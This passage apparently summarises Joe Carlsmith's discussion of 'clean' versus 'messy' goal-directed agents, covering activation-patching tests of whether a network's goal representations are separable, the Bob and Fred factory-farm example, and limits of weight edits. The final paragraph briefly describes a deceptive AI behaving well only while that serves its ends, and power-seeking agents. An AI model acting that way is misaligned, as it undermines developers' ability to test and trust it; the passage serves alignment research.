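Carlsmith thinks people fall somewhere between explicit means-end reasoning and rules of thumb. They can reason out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also grab a cookie from the jar without having decided to. The balance depends partly on an agent's circumstances. Varied surroundings favour explicit reasoning, while the need to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts may fail badly in cryptocurrency.

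An agent might compute the key's value in unfamiliar mazes and use a rule of thumb in familiar ones. Reporting the computed share separately for each type of maze deals with this well enough.

Entangled parts are a worse problem. Suppose the activity that represents the gem's worth, g, also directs the network's attention to doors. When researchers patch g from 10 to 5, the network's estimated probability that the key fits, p, also falls from 1 to 0.8. The key's value drops to 0.729 × 5 × 0.8 = 2.92 instead of the 3.65 that planning predicts. The sensible next step is to repeat the patch while holding the activity for p at its old level. If the value is then 3.65, the two quantities are separable. If every attempt to hold p fixed also undoes the change in g, the network has no end representation that researchers can alter by itself, and the criterion can't settle the question. A sufficiently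 flexible translation of the activity could always make the parts look separate, but the separation would then come from the translation rather than the network.

Carlsmith gives a human example of values mixed up with skills. Bob, who cares deeply about animals, takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Fred has no feelings about animals or the money and simply loves doing this kind of work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob hesitates to push animals into cages and is distracted by horror. Switching off Bob's compassion would remove his reason for working there but also make him better at the job, so an observer who measured only his output would have trouble interpreting the result.

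The same entanglement limits what weight edits can do. In a clean agent, a small change to the weights could replace the goal without changing the engine that pursues it. Carlsmith doubts this would work in a messy agent, where a new goal might require wide changes to heuristics, tastes and habits of attention. So if extra training on worthless gems fails to lower the key's value, that value may have been stored separately from the start, or it may have depended on the gem in a way that such a small change could not affect.

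Carlsmith says he is unclear about the distinction, partly because it depends on the level of description. Even the cleanest planner consists of small operations, none of which pursues anything, so a researcher who studies network A one multiplication at a time will find only reflexes. It is therefore reasonable to look for the end, the link and the value signal at several scales, from single directions in the activity to whole layers, before calling a network messy.

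Messy agents can still be dangerous. People are messy in this sense, and some of them seek power very effectively. Carlsmith suggests that long-term deception may need a cleaner structure than ordinary helpfulness, because a deceiver has to behave well only while it calculates that doing so still serves its ends. If so, the agents whose ends matter most to their developers may also be among the easier ones to test. For other agents, developers can still use behavioural tests even when internal tests give no answer.
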